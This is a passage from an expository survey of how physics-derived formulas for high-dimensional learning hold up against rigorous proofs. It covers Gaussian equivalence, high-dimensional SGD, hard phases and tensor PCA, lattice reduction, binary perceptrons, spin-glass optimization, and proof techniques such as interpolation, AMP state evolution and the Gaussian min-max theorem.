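The bound also grows near n = d, where the limit formula becomes less accurate. It contains a factor κ^(−9.5), where κ is the smaller of λ/λ* and 1 − λ/λ*. In the least-squares example with a vanishing penalty, κ tends to 0.5 for n = 200 and to 0.02 for n = 102, so the factor grows from about 700 to about 10^16. The limit formula is off by a factor of only 2 at n = 102, so the bound is far too loose there. It also contains constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound therefore shows that the formula becomes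 unreliable near n = d, but not how large the error is.

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) covers the version of ridge regression in which a kernel replaces the inputs with a possibly infinite list of features. It also covers generalized cross-validation, which estimates the test error from the training data alone. One worked example is a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two points on a sphere.

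### Inputs that are far from Gaussian

Cheng and Montanari allow non-Gaussian inputs. Once the covariance is factored out, the coordinates may be independent with light tails, or dependent if they satisfy a concentration condition. The proof needs this condition because xᵀMx has to stay close to its mean for any fixed matrix M. They describe inputs without this property as an interesting question for further research.

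A small change to the least-squares example shows what can go wrong. Multiply each Gaussian input vector by a random number whose square is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The coordinates remain uncorrelated with variance 1, so the covariance matrix is still the identity, but the examples now differ in length, as photographs with different contrast do. In the high-dimensional limit the excess error is vT, where T solves

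½ · 1.8T/(1 + 1.8T) + ½ · 0.2T/(1 + 0.2T) = d/n.

For n = 2d the solution is T = 1.67, but vd/(n − d) gives 1.00v. This is a model error, so collecting more data at the same ratio of n to d doesn't help. The theorem's hypotheses exclude such inputs, but you can't tell that from the formula alone.

Huang and Deng give an example from deep learning. Researchers often compare the curvature of a trained network's loss with the Marchenko-Pastur law, a formula for the eigenvalues of random covariance matrices. The law is rigorous only for covariance matrices of independent samples. The eigenvalue distributions measured in trained networks have heavier tails than the law predicts.

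### Replacing nonlinear features with Gaussian ones

Most calculations so far assumed Gaussian inputs and a student that takes inner products with them. A random-feature model is closer to a neural network. It computes p features σ(w_j·x) from an input x, where the vectors w_j are random and fixed and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Training adjusts only the p coefficients θ_j that combine the features. The features depend on one another in a complicated way because they all come from the same x.

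Gaussian equivalence replaces the features, together with the signal that determines the label, with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances, so that methods for Gaussian data apply. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová were among the first to observe the equivalence, in 2020. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari proved it for ridge regression, and in 2022 Hong Hu and Yue Lu, and separately Montanari and Basil Saeed, proved it for many other losses. By then it had become a common modeling assumption because it agreed with many experiments, some with real data. Some papers adopt it without stating it.

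The proofs for general losses have three steps:

1. Find a set of coefficient vectors θ for which the student's output is nearly Gaussian, jointly with the signal.
2. Show that training ends at a θ in this set.
3. Exchange the real examples for Gaussian ones little by little, and show that the training error hardly changes.

For random features, these proofs assume that n, p and d grow in proportion. They assume this because of the quadratic part of each feature, which combines d(d + 1)/2 different products of two coordinates, or 1,275 for d = 50. If n and p are only proportional to d, the student has far too few examples and features to learn how the label depends on these products, and the nonlinear part of each feature acts like independent noise. If n and p grow like d², the student can learn quadratic functions.

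Wen and colleagues study this second regime. In their simplest example, the label is

q = ((u·x)² − 1)/√2

for some unit vector u. The inner product u·x is a standard Gaussian variable for every d, so q has the same skewed distribution however large d becomes. Its Gaussian replacement also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is positive half the time, while q is positive for only 32% of inputs. The trained student's output contains a multiple of q, so it isn't Gaussian either, and the first step of the proof fails.

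A quadratic label with random coefficients causes no such trouble, because it adds up many small contributions from different directions and the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. The fourth moment distinguishes the two cases. For polynomials of the same kind as q, with variance 1, the distribution approaches a Gaussian exactly when the fourth moment approaches 3, and the fourth moment of q is 15.

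Whether Gaussian equivalence gives the right answer also depends on the loss function. It still does when both training and testing use the squared error, because the result then depends only on means and covariances. Wen and colleagues ran simulations with d = 50 and n = 1,250 for two kinds of label, one that depends on a single direction and one with random coefficients. They trained with the squared loss or the hinge loss of support vector machines, and tested with the squared error or the fraction of wrong labels. Gaussian equivalence predicts the same error for both kinds of label. It was right in five of the eight combinations of label, training loss and test loss, and wrong in the three that had a single-direction label and at least one loss other than the squared error.

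Their correction keeps u·x and its square and replaces only the rest with Gaussian variables. They prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors in the limit. It also predicts how many features the student needs to fit all its training labels. In simulations with 1,125 examples, the corrected prediction matched the observed transition, while plain Gaussian equivalence did not.

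The new theorem also applies only when σ is a polynomial whose linear part shrinks as d grows and the loss has three bounded derivatives. The ReLU fails the first condition and the hinge loss fails the second, so some of the simulations that support the corrected formula lie outside the theorem. The result for the test error needs further assumptions, because a small change in the data can move the best θ a long way while barely changing the lowest training loss.

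Even when n, p and d are proportional, the recipe contains an easily overlooked choice. If the label is a function of q, a theorist can treat either q or u·x as the signal to replace. For the same data, only replacing u·x gives the correct answer. Wen and colleagues also cite failures for data with several clusters, for example when the clusters have different covariances.

### A step size at which gradient flow is no longer accurate

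Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one new example at each step and changes the weights by a step size δ times the negative gradient of the loss on that example. In the classical theory, the number of weights is fixed and δ goes to zero. The noise then averages out, and the weights follow gradient flow, a smooth descent on the average loss.

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) lets the dimension d grow as the step size δ shrinks. The gradient noise is of order 1 in each of d coordinates, so one step adds roughly δ²d to the squared length of the weights. The weights change noticeably over about 1/δ steps, and in that time the noise adds a total of about δd. This total vanishes if δ is much smaller than 1/d, but not at the critical step size δ = c/d, where c is a constant.

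Principal component analysis makes the effect easy to calculate. Each example is a noisy matrix λvvᵀ + W, where v is an unknown unit vector and the entries of W are independent standard Gaussian variables. SGD adjusts a vector x to make xxᵀ match the examples. Let m = x·v, and let r² be the squared length of the part of x orthogonal to v. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, in the limit, these two numbers follow

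dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²) and dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c),

where one unit of t is 1/δ steps. Gradient flow corresponds to c = 0. In that case r² goes to zero and x ends up pointing exactly along v or −v, unless m starts at zero. For positive c, r² goes to c instead, and m² goes to λ − c, or to zero if λ is smaller than c. The cosine of the angle between x and v, up to sign, is then √(1 − c/λ).

With c = 1, the cosine is only 0.41 at λ = 1.2, and the algorithm learns nothing about v at λ = 0.8, although gradient flow predicts perfect recovery in both cases. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both cases with d = 1,500 and compared the trajectories with the fixed points of the corrected equations.

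From a random start, m is only about 1/√d, and noise matters as much as the average motion. Under the equations with c = 1, m moves back toward zero if λ is below 1 and away from zero if λ is above 1. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, finds a similar distinction for phase retrieval, in which the student must recover a vector from inner products whose signs are missing. There, the step size and noise level determine whether a fixed point attracts or repels the student.

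Physicists had already seen the correction in studies of teacher-student networks, which Ben Arous and colleagues credit and which go back to work by David Saad and Sara Solla in 1995. A heuristic calculation had avoided the error, which came from applying the classical theory in high dimension. The theorem adds general conditions under which a few summary numbers are enough to describe SGD. It also shows that, for a given problem and choice of summary numbers, the correction can appear at only one scaling of the step size, and that gradient flow is accurate at smaller scalings.

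### When simulations find the boundary

Simulations can also reveal where a formula stops being correct, so finding such a boundary doesn't always require a theorem. Numerical experiments did show that Gaussian equivalence can fail, and a few runs of least squares at n = 102 would cast doubt on the limit formula. But how reliably a simulation finds a boundary depends on what the experimenter varies, how much the results fluctuate and how large a system the computer can handle.

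With λ = 1.2 and a step size of δ = 0.001, gradient flow predicts a cosine of 1 on the principal-component problem. At d = 100, where c is 0.1, the cosine is 0.96, close to the prediction. At d = 1,000 it falls to 0.41, and from d = 1,200 onward SGD learns nothing. An experimenter would find this failure only by increasing d without reducing δ. Similarly, someone who tests Gaussian equivalence only on labels with random coefficients, a natural choice for artificial data, will see agreement for every loss.

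Large fluctuations make averages misleading. In the least-squares example with n = 102, the excess error has infinite variance, so the average over a thousand runs will usually be below the true mean of 100v, and the usual error bars are unreliable. Ben Arous and colleagues describe another case, in which a two-layer network learns a version of the XOR problem. Clusters at opposite corners of a square share a label. With random initial weights and very little noise in the data, the network first settles on a poor classifier with probability 29/32. The probability that five independent runs all do so is 61%, and an experimenter who saw this happen might conclude that the network never learns the task directly.

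Simulation size is the hardest constraint on testing Gaussian equivalence in the quadratic regime. With d = 1,000, a simulation needs about a million examples and a million features, and the table of feature values alone takes 8 terabytes in double precision. Wen and colleagues therefore used d between 30 and 50. They prove that the gap in training error between the real and the corrected model shrinks at least as fast as d^(−c) for some unspecified positive c. If c were 0.1, d^(−c) would still be 0.68 at d = 50.

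The limit theorems don't establish whether Gaussian equivalence holds in the simulation at d = 50, because its 1,250 examples equal both 25d and d²/2. If n = 25d as d grows, the equivalence becomes exact for labels that depend on u·x, under the hypotheses of the earlier proofs. If n = d²/2, it stays wrong for the same labels unless both losses are quadratic. The only way to learn that the equivalence already fails at d = 50 was to run the simulation.

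## Predictions that no fast algorithm exists

All the formulas so far predict a number, such as an error or a capacity. Physicists also use the same calculations to predict that no fast algorithm can solve a task. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A prediction that no fast algorithm exists covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so one new method can refute it.

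In the planted clique problem, each pair among N people is friends with probability 1/2. Someone then picks k people at random and makes them all friends with one another, and the task is to find this group from the list of friendships. For N = 10,000, an exhaustive search succeeds once k exceeds about 2 log₂ N, or 27. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, reports that the best known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least some fixed fraction of √N, where √N is 100 in this example. Researchers call this a computational-to-statistical gap, because the data contain enough information to find the group but no known fast algorithm can do it.

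### Two maxima of the free energy

Physicists look for such gaps in the shape of the free energy. For example, in the Curie-Weiss magnet from the first section, at β = 1.4 and with an external field of h = 0.05, φ(m) has two maxima, at m ≈ 0.85 and m ≈ −0.76. The one at 0.85 is higher, so nearly all the probability is there. But if every spin starts at −1 and the spins flip one at a time, the magnet settles near −0.76 and stays there for a time that grows exponentially with d. The lower maximum disappears only when h exceeds about 0.108, according to a formula that Zdeborová and Krzakala give.

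In a learning problem, the overlap with the hidden teacher replaces m. Li (2026), in *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials*, studies data of the form Y = θθᵀ/√d + W, where θ is a hidden vector with independent entries from a known distribution and W is Gaussian noise. Up to a sign, the function to examine is

F(q) = ρq/2 − q²/4 − I(q).

Here ρ is the mean square of an entry of θ, and I(q) is the mutual information between one entry θ_i and the noisy observation √q·θ_i + z, with z standard Gaussian. The slope of I(q) is e(q)/2, where e(q) is the smallest possible mean squared error in estimating θ_i from that observation. F therefore rises exactly where q is smaller than ρ − e(q).

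AMP starts at q = 0, and according to state evolution each round replaces q by ρ − e(q). This moves q uphill on F until it reaches the first maximum. The best possible estimate corresponds to the highest maximum, and its error is ρ − q at that point. If the first maximum is also the highest, AMP is optimal. If the highest maximum is at a larger q, the problem is in a hard phase, where AMP stays at the lower maximum although the data determine a better answer.

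The perceptron has a hard phase when the teacher's weights are ±1. According to the 2019 paper by Barbier and coauthors, AMP needs about 1.49 examples per weight to learn without errors, while the best possible student needs 1.245.

Mathematicians can prove where the maxima are and where AMP stops, but this doesn't prove that every other fast algorithm stops there too. Zdeborová and Krzakala write that a physicist who sees the same barrier for several methods tends to conjecture that it is universal. Wein doesn't expect anyone to prove a general conjecture of this type, because it would imply P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. Simulations can test AMP's predicted error, but they can't rule out a better fast algorithm that nobody has written yet.

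*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) defines the computational threshold as the point below which no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. Most available theorems are reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for the statistical problem would also solve another problem that researchers already believe is hard.

Community detection, the task of sorting the members of a network into groups, has a prediction of each kind. Decelle and coauthors used belief propagation to predict how distinct the groups must be for anyone to detect them. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), Mossel and coauthors and Massoulié later proved this threshold. Similar methods predict a hard phase for more than three groups of equal size, but this is still a conjecture.

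### Tensor principal component analysis

The version of the claim that uses AMP as a stand-in for all fast algorithms fails for tensor principal component analysis, which Montanari and Emile Richard proposed in 2014. The data are a three-dimensional table of numbers,

Y_ijk = λ x_i x_j x_k + G_ijk,

where x is a hidden vector of d entries ±1, G is Gaussian noise and λ is the strength of the signal. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, compare the λ that different methods need. The values below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

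| Method | Signal needed | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d^(−1) | 0.0001 |
| Best known polynomial-time methods | d^(−3/4) | 0.001 |
| AMP, gradient descent, Langevin dynamics | d^(−1/2) | 0.01 |

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added noise. The methods in the last row all improve a guess u little by little. The simplest replaces each u_i by the sum of Y_ijk u_j u_k over all j and k, then rescales u to length √d. If m = u·x/d is the overlap with the hidden vector, the signal contributes λd²m² to each new entry, and the noise contributes about d. The new overlap is therefore about λdm², as long as this is small. It exceeds the old overlap only if λdm is above 1. A random first guess has an overlap of about 1/√d, so λ has to exceed 1/√d. A guess that already has a large overlap needs only a λ well above 1/d to stay near x, so the larger λ is needed only to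 improve on a random first guess.

A short calculation in linear algebra avoids this difficulty. It flattens the table into a matrix M with d rows and d² columns and takes the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ. Noise alone gives eigenvalues within about 2d^(3/2) of d², and the signal adds λ²d³ in the direction of x. The signal stands out once λ²d³ exceeds order d^(3/2), or equivalently once λ exceeds order d^(−3/4). Unlike the guess u, this method uses information about pairs of entries. It also works on data with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't depend on the data being unrealistically exact.

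Wein and colleagues traced AMP's failure to the physics approximation it is derived from, the Bethe free energy. This is only the first level of a hierarchy that goes back to work by Kikuchi in 1951. Higher levels describe the dependence among larger groups of variables. For each level ℓ, the researchers derived an algorithm that tracks groups of ℓ entries and takes time d^(O(ℓ)).

The construction is simplest for a four-dimensional table, where level 2 is enough. The algorithm builds a matrix with one row and one column for every pair of indices. The entry in row {i, j} and column {k, l} is Y_ijkl, or zero if the pairs share an index. The vector with entries x_i x_j is nearly an eigenvector of the signal part, with an eigenvalue of about λd²/2. The noise has eigenvalues of order d, up to logarithmic factors, so the method works for λ above order 1/d. AMP needs a λ of order 1/√d here too.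 Higher levels detect weaker signals but take more computing time, and this tradeoff matches that of sum-of-squares, a hierarchy of convex optimization methods from computer science.

The Kikuchi hierarchy shows that physics can account for the gap, but it came after sum-of-squares researchers had found the better threshold. In the example above, a physicist who trusted AMP in 2014 would have declared the problem hard for every λ between 0.0001 and 0.01, but it is easy between 0.001 and 0.01. The Kikuchi hierarchy has also been difficult to extend. Wein reports that it works for tensor principal component analysis and a few related problems, but not for planted clique, where AMP also falls short. AMP finds groups as small as √(N/e) people, or 61 out of 10,000, while slower polynomial-time algorithms find groups as small as any fixed fraction of √N. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection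 of open problems, still lists a conjecture about the threshold of the Kikuchi matrix.

### Exact data and lattice reduction

Zdeborová and Krzakala knew of another counterexample, planted XOR-SAT, in 2015. It has d unknown bits and n equations, each stating whether the sum of three of the bits is odd or even. The task is to decide whether a hidden assignment satisfies all the equations or the right-hand sides are random. Methods from physics and several others fail until n reaches about d^(3/2), which is a million equations for d = 10,000. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, succeeds once n is somewhat larger than d. Zdeborová and Krzakala therefore call the conjecture about all polynomial algorithms false, and add that elimination does not tolerate noise. If a small fraction of the equations is wrong, researchers believe the problem is hard below d^(3/2).

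XOR-SAT became harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of arithmetic with bits when researchers applied lattice basis reduction to ordinary regression. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. The LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász finds a fairly short vector in a lattice in polynomial time.

Suppose the teacher has d weights that are 0 or 1, and the student sees one exact measurement y = a₁w₁ + … + a_d w_d. For whole numbers z₀, …, z_d and a very large constant K, form the vector

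(z₀, …, z_d, K(z₀y − a₁z₁ − … − a_d z_d)).

These vectors form a lattice. With z₀ = 1 and z_i = w_i, the last entry is zero and the vector is short. Unless the z's are very large, other choices leave a mismatch in the last entry, which multiplication by K makes enormous. LLL may return a vector up to about 2^(d/2) times longer than the shortest, so the measurement must be precise enough to distinguish the true weights from all other candidates up to that length. The standard guarantee requires coefficients with about d²/2 binary digits, or 1,250 for d = 50.

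David Gamarnik, Eren Can Kızıldağ and Ilias Zadik used this idea to solve noiseless regression with discrete weights, for which even a single measurement can be enough, whereas the usual AMP analysis assumes a number proportional to d. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) extended the approach to phase retrieval, where the signs of the measurements are missing. Its algorithm needs the smallest possible number of noiseless examples and gets around earlier hardness results for gradient-based methods.

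The gap can be very large. Suppose a vector of d entries ±1 is hidden in an otherwise random k-dimensional subspace. Wein's survey reports that the standard methods need k well below √d, which is 100 for d = 10,000, while LLL works up to k = 9,999. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) explains that lattice methods such as LLL need values that are exactly ±1 or errors that are exponentially small. With noise that shrinks only like a power of 1/d, a version of one of the solved problems becomes provably hard, assuming that certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard.

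The lattice results showed that the prediction concerns problems with noise, a condition that papers on hard phases had often left unstated. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) points out that a precise conjecture in the field covers only noisy versions of problems, so the paper's fast algorithm doesn't contradict the conjecture. But under that conjecture's definition, planted clique counts as noiseless, because redrawing a small fraction of the friendships would break up the group. Restricting the prediction strictly to noisy problems would therefore exclude the field's standard example of a hard problem.

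### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

For the Ising perceptron, physicists had an argument for hardness that doesn't involve AMP. A typical solution has no other solution nearby, as Gong and Li proved for every ratio α above zero. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time would therefore have no information showing that it was approaching a solution. Several fast algorithms do find solutions, although this argument suggests that none can at any α. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1998 algorithm by Kim and Roche that works for α below 0.005, and a recent one by Li, Schramm and Zhou that works up to 0.1. Jo and Lee's online method reaches 0.327, which is still well below capacity.

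In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and other physicists proposed that algorithms succeed by finding large, well-connected clusters that contain an exponentially small fraction of the solutions. A solution drawn at random is almost never in such a cluster, so calculations about typical solutions miss these clusters.

Mathematicians first proved that typical solutions are isolated for the symmetric binary perceptron, which replaces the condition g·w ≥ 0 with |g·w| ≤ κ√d for a constant κ. If w satisfies this condition, so does −w, so the solutions average to zero. This removes the shifting barycenter that makes the original model difficult. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, then proved that the rare clusters exist. At low α, both models have a connected cluster that stretches across almost the whole space of weights, and an efficient algorithm based on majority votes finds solutions in it.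 They also proved that, closer to capacity, the symmetric model has clusters whose diameter is proportional to d, but they needed extra assumptions to prove this for the original model.

The explanation also requires that algorithms do not find isolated solutions. Gong and colleagues studied stable algorithms, whose output hardly changes when a tiny part of the data is redrawn. If such an algorithm finds an isolated solution both before and after the change, there must be exactly one solution near its output. They show that the probability of there being none or more than one is at least about 2s²/9, where s is the algorithm's probability of finding an isolated solution. That probability is also at most about 1 − s, so s cannot exceed 0.842. For a stable algorithm that nearly always finds some solution, such as Kim and Roche's, the chance that the solution is isolated goes to zero.

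Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which fix the weights one at a time. The probability that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution goes to zero at every α, even with unlimited computing time. Once the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights, at most one choice of the remaining weights can give an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together to be isolated. The algorithm would have to guess every remaining weight correctly without access to the later data.

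The 2015 proposal has held up well, but the older inference that isolated solutions make a problem hard was wrong. Nobody knows how far above 0.327 fast algorithms can work. Li and Schoenbach expect an AMP algorithm by Huang, Sellke and Sun to do better than Jo and Lee's, but no one has yet solved its equations numerically to find out by how much.

### Optimizing a spin glass

The perceptron proofs confirmed and sharpened a proposal by physicists. For spin glasses, proofs produced algorithms with guarantees that physicists lacked. Parisi's formula gives the lowest energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model but doesn't provide a way to find an arrangement with that energy.

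Eliran Subag found a method in 2018 for spherical spin glasses, in which the spins are real numbers and only their total squared length is fixed at d. A four-spin version has the objective

H(σ) = d^(−3/2) Σ g_ijkl σ_i σ_j σ_k σ_l,

which one wants to make as large as possible. The algorithm starts at σ = 0 and takes many small steps, each perpendicular to the current σ and in the direction in which H curves upward most. When σ has squared length td, the curvature in that direction makes H/d grow at a rate of √12·t. Adding up the steps from t = 0 to t = 1 gives √12/2, or about 1.732. The true maximum is about 1.794, so the algorithm comes within 3.5% of it.

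Andrea Montanari soon afterwards gave an algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model itself, a form of AMP that uses Parisi's solution to choose its steps. For any fixed accuracy, such as within 1% of the lowest energy, the running time grows only as d². His theorem assumes that the overlaps in Parisi's solution fill an interval without gaps at low temperature, which physicists believed but had not proved. This continuous form of replica symmetry breaking provides a path that an algorithm can follow, even though replica symmetry breaking is usually considered a sign of difficulty.

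In 2021 Brice Huang and Mark Sellke proved a matching limit for Lipschitz algorithms, in which a small change in the data changes the output at most proportionally. This class includes gradient descent and AMP with a fixed number of rounds. Running such an algorithm on many copies of the data that share varying amounts of randomness produces outputs that form a tree with many branches, all reaching a good value of H. Huang and Sellke showed that no such tree exists above a certain value. For the four-spin model this value is 1.732, which Subag's method achieves.

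Physicists already knew the number 1.732 because Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan had found in 1993 that the dynamics of this model slows down at that level after sudden cooling. The theorems added an explicit algorithm that reaches the level and a proof that a whole class of stable algorithms cannot exceed it. These additions support Zdeborová's claim that proofs have given physicists insights they lacked. But the proof does not cover Gaussian elimination or LLL, which are not stable.

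### How the restricted prediction has held up

Defenders of hard phases can now prove that a specific class of algorithms fails and use this as evidence that a noisy problem is hard. They no longer need to claim that AMP represents all fast algorithms. For example, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) derives both the statistical and the computational limit from a single function, as physicists do, but treats AMP as optimal only among first-order methods.

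Wein prefers the class of low-degree polynomials, which estimate each unknown with a polynomial in the data. Counting triangles in a network takes a polynomial of degree 3. Polynomials of degree proportional to log d capture many eigenvector methods. Suppose noise gives a matrix 10,000 eigenvalues of size at most 1 and the signal gives one of size 1.1. Without the signal, the 98th powers of the eigenvalues sum to at most 10,000, but the signal's eigenvalue alone adds about 11,400.

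Low-degree polynomials give the right thresholds for tensor principal component analysis and planted clique, where AMP doesn't. Wein lists dozens of other problems in which low-degree polynomials fail roughly where known fast algorithms fail. This is good evidence for the method, though the list leaves out known counterexamples by design, and a match means only that nobody has found a better algorithm so far.

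In 2026 Li connected the two approaches for the noisy matrix problem described above. If the entries of θ have a nonzero mean and light tails, no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than d^(1/60) has a smaller limiting error than AMP. Earlier work had proved this only for a fixed degree. The theorem covers the degrees that matter in Wein's framework because d^(1/60) eventually outgrows log d, but that happens only once d reaches about 10^153. Even for degree 1 and entries that are 0 or 1, the sharper version of Li's bound has an error term of 2^102/d, or about 5 × 10^30/d. Li did not try to optimize these constants, so the true range is probably much wider.

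Extending such results to every fast algorithm remains risky. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins stated a precise conjecture that low-degree polynomials are as good as any polynomial-time algorithm on a class of symmetric, noisy detection problems. The conjecture was corrected once, and in 2025 Buhai and coauthors refuted it with a problem built from an error-correcting code. The example is artificial, and Wein still thinks that some version holds for a broad class of natural problems, but nobody has managed to define that class. He considers the question especially important for cryptography, where some recent systems rely on low-degree results as evidence that attackers cannot break them.

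## Methods that came out of the proofs and found other uses

Supporters of rigor claim that proving a formula physicists already trust often produces a technique that solves other problems, as happened with the spin-glass algorithms. Four techniques provide a test of this claim, because many researchers now use them without any interest in the original formulas. In each case, the usefulness might come from the theorem or only from a calculation in its proof, which someone could have found without proving anything.

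### Deforming a hard model into an easy one

Guerra bounded the free energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model by interpolation. The random couplings g_ij between the spins make the average of log Z hard to compute, but it could be computed in one line if each spin were instead subject only to its own random field. Guerra mixed the two models and tracked the free energy as the mixture changed.

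A simple version of his argument uses a single number q between 0 and 1, which the theorist can choose freely. For t between 0 and 1, let

H_t(σ) = β√(t/d) Σ g_ij σ_i σ_j + β√((1 − t)q) Σ z_i σ_i,

where the z_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let φ(t) be the average of (1/d) log Σ exp(H_t(σ)), with the sum over all 2^d arrangements. At t = 1 this is the free energy of the original model. At t = 0 the spins are independent, and φ(0) = E log(2 cosh(β√q z)).

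The next step is to differentiate φ. For a standard Gaussian g, E[g f(g)] = E[f′(g)], and this identity removes the random numbers from the derivative. What remains depends only on the overlap R = σ·σ′/d between two independent draws σ and σ′ from the mixed model:

φ′(t) = (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4) E(R − q)².

The last term is a square with a minus sign, so it can only lower the derivative. Leaving it out and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

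φ(1) ≤ E log(2 cosh(β√q z)) + (β²/4)(1 − q)²

for every d, every temperature and every q. The right-hand side is Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's replica-symmetric formula of 1975, so their incorrect solution is still a valid bound. The term left out also shows when the formula is exact. The overlap between two draws has to settle at a single value q, which is the assumption of replica symmetry. Guerra replaced the number q with Parisi's nested structure and obtained Parisi's formula as a bound.

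Interpolation was easy to apply to inference because the teacher-student models have the same Gaussian ingredients. In the Bayes-optimal setting, the overlap settles at one value. Barbier and coauthors let q change with t to follow it, so the squared term vanishes in the limit and the bound becomes an equality. They proved the formula for generalized linear models this way, and Aubin and coauthors treated the committee machine similarly. Other researchers have used interpolation for random logic puzzles and error-correcting codes. For codes, even a one-sided bound is useful because it limits how much noise any decoder can tolerate.

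These uses need the proof because interpolation produces an inequality, whereas a replica calculation produces a number without showing whether the true value lies above or below it. But interpolation is much better at confirming a formula than at finding one, because the theorist has to know which easy model to start from, and that choice usually comes from the replica formula.

### The distribution of an estimator's errors

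AMP and state evolution began as heuristics. David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari supported them in 2009 with informal arguments and simulations. Bayati and Montanari (2010) then proved the theorem in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, which appeared in a journal in 2011.

Their student has to recover a vector x with d entries from n noisy measurements y = Ax + noise. The entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, and the noise has variance σ². In each round, AMP takes its current estimate x_t and its corrected residual z_t, forms r = x_t + Aᵀz_t, and applies a function η to every entry of r to get the next estimate. Bayati and Montanari proved that the entries of r behave like x_i + τZ, where Z is standard Gaussian and τ changes from round to round according to

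τ²_next = σ² + (d/n) · E[(η(X + τZ) − X)²].

Here X is a randomly chosen entry of x. The first term is the measurement noise, and the second is interference from entries that the algorithm has not yet estimated correctly. The theorem applies to the average of any reasonably smooth function of the estimate and the true value, so it gives the whole distribution of the errors, not just their mean square.

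The result would be easy to prove if the algorithm used a new matrix A in every round, because the current estimate would then be independent of the matrix. The real algorithm reuses A. Bayati and Montanari handled this with a technique that Erwin Bolthausen had developed for spin glasses. After a few rounds, the algorithm has used only the products of A (and its transpose) with a few vectors. Given those products, A has the same distribution as a known matrix plus a fresh Gaussian matrix restricted to the remaining directions. Only a few directions out of thousands are lost, so the randomness in each round is still almost entirely new. The Onsager term cancels the unwanted effect of the known part. Without that term, as in an older algorithm called iterative soft thresholding, state evolution fails even for infinitely large systems.

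Statisticians can turn the theorem into confidence intervals. Since r_i is close to x_i + τZ, the interval from r_i − 1.96τ to r_i + 1.96τ contains the true x_i for about 95% of the entries. They can estimate τ² without knowing x, because it is approximately the mean square of the entries of z_t. If x_i is zero, r_i/τ is standard normal, which gives a significance test.

Suppose there are half as many measurements as unknowns, the noise variance is 0.1, and 5% of the entries of x are 5 or −5 while the rest are zero. Let η move every entry of r toward zero by 1.4τ and set entries smaller than that in magnitude to zero. State evolution then settles at τ = 0.41, so the 95% interval is r_i ± 0.81. An analyst who counted only the measurement noise would use ± 0.62, and those intervals would contain the truth for only about 87% of the entries.

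Adel Javanmard and Montanari developed tests and intervals of this kind around 2013 for the LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. In 2019 Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès used AMP to prove that when the number of inputs is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, ordinary logistic regression gives coefficients that are too large on average, and the textbook standard errors are too small.

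The 2009 heuristic was enough to calculate all of these intervals. But a significance test should have a known rate of false alarms, and the theorem gives conditions under which that rate really is 5%. These conditions are demanding, because Bayati and Montanari proved the result only for Gaussian matrices, though they expected it to hold for many others. The guarantee is also an average over entries, so it does not ensure 95% coverage for any particular entry. Someone with real data would still have to check the coverage by simulation.

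The theorem also gave a foundation to older work. Bayati and Montanari mention hundreds of papers that used the replica method to study multi-user detection, the task of separating the signals of many users who share a channel. Engineers had used the formulas from this work for years without a proof. Belief propagation, from which AMP descends, spread in the same way. Robert Gallager proposed a version for decoding in the early 1960s, long before anyone could prove how well it worked on large codes.

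### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

Proofs through AMP are long because they follow an algorithm round by round. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem needs no algorithm. It applies to problems of the form

min over w, max over u, of u·Gw + ψ(w, u),

where G is an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The theorem compares this with a simpler problem,

min over w, max over u, of |w| g·u + |u| h·w + ψ(w, u),

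where g and h are Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. If w and u range over bounded convex sets and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, the optimal value of the first problem concentrates wherever that of the second does. With 1,000 examples and 500 weights, 1,500 random numbers replace 500,000.

Least squares shows how much easier this makes the calculation. Let e be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, and let ε be the vector of label noise, with variance v. Training minimizes the length of Ge − ε, which is the maximum of u·(Ge − ε) over vectors u of length at most 1. In the simpler problem, the best u gives the length of |e|g − ε plus h·e. If e has length r, the first part is about √(n(r² + v)) in every direction. The second part is smallest when e points away from h, where it is about −r√d. Only one number is left to choose, the r that minimizes

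√(n(r² + v)) − r√d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r² = vd/(n − d), the limit formula for the excess error from the section on boundary cases. A short extra argument shows that the student's error in the original problem also has length r. For other convex losses, such as those used in logistic regression and support vector machines, the same steps reduce the problem to a minimization over a few numbers.

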